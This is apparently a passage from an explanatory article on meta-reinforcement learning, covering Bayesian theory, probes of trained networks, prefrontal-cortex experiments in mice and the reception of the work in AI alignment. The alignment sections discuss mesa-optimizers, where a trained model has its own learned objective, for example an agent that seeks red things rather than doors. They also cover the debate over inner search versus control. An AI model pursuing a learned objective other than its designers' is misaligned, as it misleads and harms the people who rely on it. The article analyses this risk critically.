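### Why training should favour Bayesian behaviour

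A theoretical argument helps explain what these networks learn when training goes well. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, begin with prediction. Suppose a program draws a hidden task $m$ and a network has to predict each observation $x_t$ from the earlier ones, $x_{<t}$. Averaged over all the tasks that could have produced the same history, the next observation has the probability

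$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_m P(x_t\mid m,x_{<t})\,P(m\mid x_{<t}).$$

The last factor is the probability of each task given the history, according to Bayes' rule. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is lowest when the network's prediction equals the sum above. A network that fully minimises the penalty must therefore predict as though it applied Bayes' rule, without being programmed to.

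If a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of another head after two heads and one tail is $(2+1)/(3+2)=3/5$, whatever order the results came in. The counts of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain everything in the history that matters for prediction. Ortega's team trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its activations, which formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

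Wang's training objective is the expected reward averaged over the task distribution, so a policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal by definition. Ortega's team call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds this optimum, and say that whether it holds depends on the network, its memory, the optimiser and the tasks. Training fell short for RL² with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Being optimal on this average also doesn't determine what the network will do with histories unlike those in its training.

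### Testing the theory inside the network

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on small tasks with known solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting coin tosses or draws from a bell curve, and four were two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten LSTMs on each one.

The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents, making nearly the same predictions and earning nearly the same reward in the bandit tasks. The Bayesian agent in those tasks used the Gittins index, which was not exactly optimal for them. One of the tasks had the same independent arms as Wang's first experiment, but fewer pulls and a different outer algorithm. All ten runs on that task converged on similar behaviour, which is better evidence of reliability than Wang's results from the best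 five of 100 settings.

Mikulik's team also tested whether simpler strategies would suffice by training networks without recurrence that received only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly, and the benefit of longer ones varied by task. This supports the stronger reading of Wang's first claim, because it rules out strategies that use only the last one or two results.

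Similar behaviour can still come from different computations. To compare those, the team borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if every internal state of the second has a counterpart in the first, such that the same inputs lead to matching states and the same outputs. The test went as follows:

1. Give the network and the Bayesian agent the same sequence of inputs and record their internal states.
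2. Compress the network's state to as many numbers as the Bayesian agent needs, between two and four.
3. Train a separate small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and check the translation on new episodes.
4. Put the translated state into the other agent and compare the two agents' outputs.

Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well for both states and outputs, but translating in the opposite direction often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik's team think this is because the network stores more about the past than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts and so the same Bayesian state, but they may leave the network in two different states, in which case the Bayesian state isn't enough to determine the network's state.

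In many cases, the translation of the states was also no more accurate for a trained network than for an untrained one with random weights. A large random network tends to enter a different state after every different history, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from it even though the network has learned nothing. Mikulik's team call this a reservoir effect. The successful half of the test adds less than it seems to, because if the translator can recover the counts from a network that already behaves like the Bayesian agent, the outputs will match after translation almost automatically.

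The NeurIPS reviews published with the paper raised related objections. One reviewer couldn't tell whether the structural match came from the translator. Another wanted tests on tasks outside the training distribution, where the extra information in the network's state might lead to different behaviour. A third thought the claims went beyond the findings and called the amount of training "eye-watering" for functions this simple. Learning a two-armed bandit took 100 million steps, compared with two million pulls in Wang's first experiment. The reviewers nevertheless came to favour the paper, and its final abstract is more cautious about how far the method would extend.

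### Beliefs about the task

If the activations track which task the agent is in, an agent that is told the task should behave the same way. Alver and Precup built such an agent for the ten-pull bandit, where one arm always gives a reward. They erased its memory after every pull but told it the task from the second pull on. It behaved like the ordinary recurrent agent. They got the same result in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, where both agents searched during the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second.

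Alver and Precup conclude that the activations act as a belief state, a probability for each possible task given the history. The experiments are too simple to establish this. There were only two tasks, and a single pull or a single visit to the goal was enough to identify the current one. After that, a belief state contains no more information than a memory of where the reward was. Alver and Precup also attribute the failures on harder benchmarks to the network's inability to form an accurate belief. This after-the-fact explanation may be right, but nobody measured beliefs in those networks.

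The two-step task is a better test because its rewards are unreliable and the agent has to weigh several of them. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted four kinds of model to the networks' choice probabilities: simple model-free learning, the reward-as-cue rule, planning with a model, and inference of the latent state. Planning and latent-state inference fit best overall, but only latent-state inference also matched how the probabilities changed from trial to trial, and that match improved with training.

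A planner and a latent-state learner can make the same choices but learn differently. The planner in such models keeps a value for each second-stage state and updates it with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A latent-state learner keeps only the probability that $S_2$ is the good state, so a reward in $S_2$ is also evidence against $S_3$, and the size of each update depends on how certain the learner already is.

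Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, made this difference visible. Most of their paper, which appeared in *Nature*, models the choices of animals and people. For the analysis of a meta-RL network, they expressed its preference between the two first-stage actions as

$$L=\log\frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)},$$

and plotted how much $L$ changed after each kind of outcome against its value beforehand. The plots for the trained network resembled those of a Bayesian learner with a single variable and looked unlike those of a planner. They also differed from the plots for animals on the same task.

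This supports what Wang's team suspected in 2016, that the network reproduces a planner's choices by representing the hidden state of the task. Although the inner procedure is still very different from the outer algorithm, which never estimates such a probability, it isn't planning in the ordinary sense.

The match with the Bayesian learner was also inexact. That learner's current preference and latest outcome fully determine its next preference. In the network, the same preference and outcome could lead to slightly different changes, depending on earlier events. Ji-An's team call this a history effect, and it fits Mikulik's finding that trained networks retain details of the past that a Bayesian agent would discard. Earlier in training, the network's internal representation differed substantially from all the standard models, so networks resemble Bayesian inference only after enough training.

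## Reception in neuroscience and AI alignment, 2018 to 2026

### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and five colleagues proposed that the brain works much like their network. In this theory, dopamine, a chemical messenger, drives the outer algorithm, and the inner procedure runs in the activity of the prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain region involved in planning and decisions.

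According to the standard theory, short bursts of dopamine carry a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. This signal changes the strength of connections in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. Two sets of findings fit this theory poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent choices and rewards and update the values of the options from trial to trial, as if the region ran its own reinforcement learning algorithm. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge about the structure of a task, which simple model-free learning would not provide.

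The 2018 theory has three premises, which closely match the setup of the 2016 paper. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network that receives information about past actions and rewards. Second, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in this network by model-free reinforcement learning. Third, the animal faces a series of related tasks. Wang's team argued that under these conditions the network's activity comes to implement a second, faster learning algorithm.

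They supported the theory with six simulations, which aimed to reproduce broad patterns in published data rather than fit the data closely. One of them concerned an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2010), in which monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. At any time, one side paid juice and the other paid nothing, and the two sides swapped roles every so often. If $V$ is the expected reward, the prediction error when a target appears is roughly

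$$\delta = V(\text{target})-V(\text{before target}),$$

because no juice has arrived yet. Suppose that the left side has been paying, but the monkey has just looked left and received nothing. The right target appears next. As an illustration, let the expected reward before any target appears be 0.5. A learner that keeps a separate value for each side still expects nothing on the right, so its error is $0-0.5=-0.5$. A learner that knows that exactly one side pays now expects juice on the right, and its error is $1-0.5=+0.5$.

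The monkeys' dopamine neurons behaved like the second learner, and so did the trained network. The network's activations tracked which side was rewarded, and its reward predictions, which are used to compute the prediction error, reflected that information. Dopamine would therefore need no special mechanism to reflect the structure of a task, because the network it trains would supply the predictions. However, the neurons responded less strongly when the monkey had only inferred the change than when it had experienced it, and the simulation did not reproduce this difference.

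Other simulations reused tasks from the 2016 paper, and some of the earlier problems remained. On the Harlow task, only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves show the average of those 14. On a task with changing payoffs, Wang and colleagues pointed out that the network's fitted learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005. This comparison means little because the fitted rate describes how far one result moves an estimated value, while the outer rate scales a change to the network's weights.

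On the two-step task, a planner's prediction errors explained 89% of the variation in one trained network's prediction errors, while those of a simple model-free learner explained almost none. This is further evidence against simple model-free learning, but weaker evidence for planning, because Ji-An and Mattar later found that latent-state inference described such networks better.

### Tests in mice

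If the theory is right, changes in connection strength should matter while an animal is learning how to learn, but neural activity alone should let an expert animal adapt from trial to trial. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick et al., 2023) tested this in a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes.

Their mice chose between two water spouts by licking left or right. On each trial, one spout had a 60% chance of being loaded with water and the other had a 10% chance, though in some blocks the chances were 52.5% and 17.5%. The probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. Over many daily sessions, the mice got better at choosing the spout that had recently given water more often.

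Hattori's team used a light-activated protein that stops neurons from strengthening their connections but leaves earlier changes intact. They switched on the light after every choice for 30 sessions. The five treated mice improved more slowly than five control mice. The same treatment had no detectable effect on the performance of another five mice that were already experts.

When the researchers silenced the region on about 13% of trials in expert mice, the mice largely stopped using recent rewards to choose and fell back on a preference for one side. Expert performance therefore depended on activity in the region but apparently not on further strengthening of its connections, as in a network with frozen weights.

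This is the most direct biological support for the theory among the experiments described here, but the treatment only delayed learning, and it left other kinds of change in the connections untouched. Hattori and colleagues also didn't manipulate dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show that dopamine does the training. As training went on, the comparison networks' activity carried more information about the difference in value between the two options, which should drive the choice, but this signal did not become significantly stronger in the mice.

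Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, directly manipulated dopamine in mice trained on a version of the two-step task in which the two second-stage states usually had opposite reward probabilities. Either planning or inference of the latent state could explain the mice's choices, so the choices alone could not separate the two, but dopamine recordings could. After a reward in one second-stage state, the dopamine response to the other state was weaker on the next trial. This fits inference of the latent state but not a planner that keeps separate values for the two states.

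The team then used light to activate dopamine neurons when the mouse learned whether it had won. If the reward's effect on the next choice came from the burst of dopamine, extra dopamine should have acted like extra reward. It had no detectable effect on the next choice in seven mice. By the team's calculation, the data were about 21 times as likely if stimulation did nothing as if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the same moment also made no difference. The stimulation itself worked, because mice stimulated straight after their first choice became more likely to repeat that choice.

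These results fit the central idea of the 2018 theory, that a trained animal can learn from a reward without dopamine changing its connections on that trial, but they fit an optional part of the theory less well. In their last simulation, Wang and colleagues gave the network the prediction error instead of the reward, because dopamine might also carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal cortex. When they artificially raised or lowered this input with the weights frozen, the network's preferences shifted. This reproduced an earlier experiment in rats, but if dopamine does carry this information, the stimulation should also have affected the mice's next choice. The main theory does not need this assumption, since the taste of the reward could carry the same information.

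Blanco-Pozo and colleagues also offered a different account of how the prefrontal cortex learns. In their model, a recurrent network learns to predict the next observation, and a separate network without memory learns values and actions from prediction errors. The model tracked the hidden state and reproduced the effects of stimulation. In Wang's model, reward trains the whole network. The mouse results don't distinguish between the two models, because a network can learn to infer a hidden state under either kind of training.

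### Wang's later position

In *Meta-learned models of cognition* (2024), Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, including Wang, recommend networks trained in this way as models of human thinking, especially where exact Bayesian calculation is too difficult. They are cautious about the brain, writing that prefrontal circuits "may constitute" a system of this kind. They also think it unlikely that people acquire their learning abilities through anything as simple as the gradient-based training used for neural networks.

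Binz and colleagues acknowledge that a fully trained network isn't guaranteed to be Bayes-optimal, and that on complex tasks researchers usually can't check whether it is. They also note that most such models have been trained on a single family of problems and probably won't generalise to very different ones. They doubt that more complex training tasks alone will fix this, and expect better architectures and outer algorithms to be necessary too.

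Wang and colleagues' position on planning has changed less since 2016. They still cite the two-step result as an example of model-based reasoning emerging inside a trained network, although the result doesn't establish that the network plans.

### Mesa-optimizers

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The paper matters to this field because a network with its own learning procedure might also have its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system represents explicitly.

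"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns mainly that a model's objective could differ from the one used to train it. It gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both objectives earn full reward in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the wrong places.

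Hubinger and colleagues cite both the 2016 paper and RL², and call this kind of research "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research", without saying that either paper produced one. In the related work section, they report the claim of an inner learning procedure as the researchers' own, but in an earlier footnote they state more firmly that RL² and similar work demonstrate that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They also describe the 2016 network as solving "extremely varied environments" without retraining. This overstates the result, because Wang's team trained separate networks for different families of tasks, and the tasks within a family were closely related.

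Under their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so the 2016 experiments couldn't settle the question for Wang's agents, because the evidence was almost entirely behavioural. Later studies looked inside such networks and found something closer to a running summary of the evidence than to a search. On a two-armed bandit, for example, an agent can keep counts of wins and losses and respond to each set of counts with a fixed choice. If those choices are right, the agent is Bayes-optimal, even though it never compares plans or represents a goal.

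The networks have a critic that predicts future reward, but once training has stopped, nothing in the setup uses this prediction to compare possible actions. The critic is therefore not evidence that a network has an internal objective by which it compares actions, although the network could still have learned to make such comparisons in its activations.

### The dispute of August 2020

In August 2020, alignment researchers argued online over what the 2018 paper implied. Some saw a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization. In their view, a second learning algorithm had appeared without anyone planning it, under conditions so general that many future systems would meet them. If the human prefrontal cortex had developed the same way, they had another reason to think that powerful learning systems tend to produce optimizers.

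Critics replied that basic theory predicts this result. Under partial observability, any good policy depends on the history, so a successfully trained agent will adapt to the results of its actions. The critics concluded that the experiments should change few people's minds about mesa-optimization. Defining the term to cover any agent that adapts with fixed weights would include almost every capable agent, and behaviour like this is hardly evidence of the internal search that a narrower definition requires.

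The critics were largely right about what the result implies, but the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find an agent that adapts. In the experiments, 36 of 50 networks fell short of top performance on the Harlow task. This gives some indication of how often training finds such an agent in practice, but it is little evidence of whether the resulting network searches.

Calling the result unplanned is also misleading. The 2016 paper deliberately extended Hochreiter's work on learning with fixed weights, so only the form of the inner procedure was unplanned. The team's success can't show how often such procedures arise when nobody is trying to produce them.

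The dispute was also about how simple the inner procedure might be. One sceptic suggested that the agent could just pick the image with the best recent record most of the time and occasionally pick at random. The reply was that these networks learn something closer to Bayesian inference, which earns more reward than such a crude rule. Mikulik's experiments later in 2020 supported the reply for small bandit tasks, but a very simple rule is enough on the Harlow task. This exchange was about how sophisticated the procedure is, and even a sophisticated one can lack a goal of its own.

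### Search, control and the default conditions

The dispute led to a distinction between inner search and inner control. A system that searches evaluates several possible actions or plans and picks one. A controller steers toward a result by responding to feedback, as a thermostat does, and may be very effective without comparing alternatives. Search seems more worrying because it can find a plan that was never tried in training, including one that serves the wrong objective.

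The distinction between search and control is a limited guide to how dangerous a system is. A controller that learns can adapt to situations its designers didn't expect, and a fast response learned in training may reproduce the results of a search. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. The best-supported description of the networks in Wang's work is control based on an estimate of the hidden state.

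Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) takes up the question of how common these procedures are. Conjecture, an AI safety company, lists four conditions:

- observations that are related to reward
- observations that are related to the agent's past actions
- a memory that lasts over time
- training on a distribution of tasks

It argues that these conditions are normal in reinforcement learning, because an agent usually sees the effects of its actions, useful agents usually need memory, and even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies.

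The last step of the argument leaves out a condition. Variation between tasks rewards adaptation only when the agent can't observe everything that matters about the current task. If the agent can see where it is, it can learn a fixed direction for every position and has nothing to infer. Agents in realistic settings often lack some of the relevant information, so the conclusion may still hold for many useful agents, but "almost every" is hard to justify. Conjecture itself calls the argument somewhat pedantic and accepts that it blurs the boundary between learning and merely adapting during a task.

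Conjecture is concerned that larger agents will learn to plan, but it doesn't treat the kind of learning the paper describes as dangerous in itself. It gives three reasons to expect planning: some agents already behave as if they plan; the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, may work in a similar way; and the mathematics of the training objective resembles planning. Conjecture calls these weak indications and describes the behavioural evidence as "currently pretty weak".

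It finds the mathematical reason the most convincing. Drawing on Ortega's work, it describes the agent's policy as an approximation of

$$P(a_t\mid h_t)=\int P(a_t\mid \psi,h_t)\,P(\psi\mid h_t)\,d\psi,$$

where $h_t$ is the history, $\psi$ stands for the hidden facts about the task, and $a_t$ is the optimal action. An agent could approximate this by imagining a few likely versions of the task, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results by how likely each version is. That would be a form of planning. Conjecture notes that an agent might instead learn shortcuts that give the answer directly.

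The eleven-armed bandit in the 2016 paper shows a further difficulty. In each possible version of that task, the best action is to pull the target arm, so before the first pull the formula gives each of the ten possible targets a probability of one tenth and the arm that reveals the target a probability of zero. This is Thompson sampling, whereas Wang's trained network pulled the informative arm first. An agent trained to maximise reward has to account for the value of information, which the formula omits. Such an agent might need more planning than Conjecture describes, or none, since the first pull in that experiment could be a fixed habit.

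### In-context learning in transformers

Most recent language models use the transformer, which lacks the recurrent state of Wang's LSTM. A transformer reads the text or events so far each time it produces an output. Its activations depend on that history, so it can adapt with frozen weights even without recurrence. Researchers call it in-context learning when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Conjecture treats this as the same phenomenon as RL².

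A language model first learns to predict text, whereas Wang's agents learned to earn reward. Ortega's argument about prediction may explain why training on text alone can produce adaptation. Examples in a prompt are evidence about what comes next, so a good predictor has to use them. The model may often be recognising a kind of task from its training, as Younger's network did with logical functions, rather than learning a new one. It doesn't need an objective of its own to recognise a task or to make better predictions about it.

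In-context reinforcement learning is closer to Wang's setup, because the agent acts and receives rewards while its weights stay fixed. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent team (2023) trained such an agent in a simulated world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Binz and colleagues report that it adapted to new problems as quickly as people did and explored in ways that looked like testing hypotheses. The range of tasks is vastly greater than in the 2016 experiments, so this is much stronger evidence that the approach can scale. But it is evidence about the agent's behaviour, and doesn't establish whether the agent has an inner objective. To find that out, researchers would have to identify an objective in its activations, or at least test the agent where the reward it trained on and some other plausible goal call for different actions.
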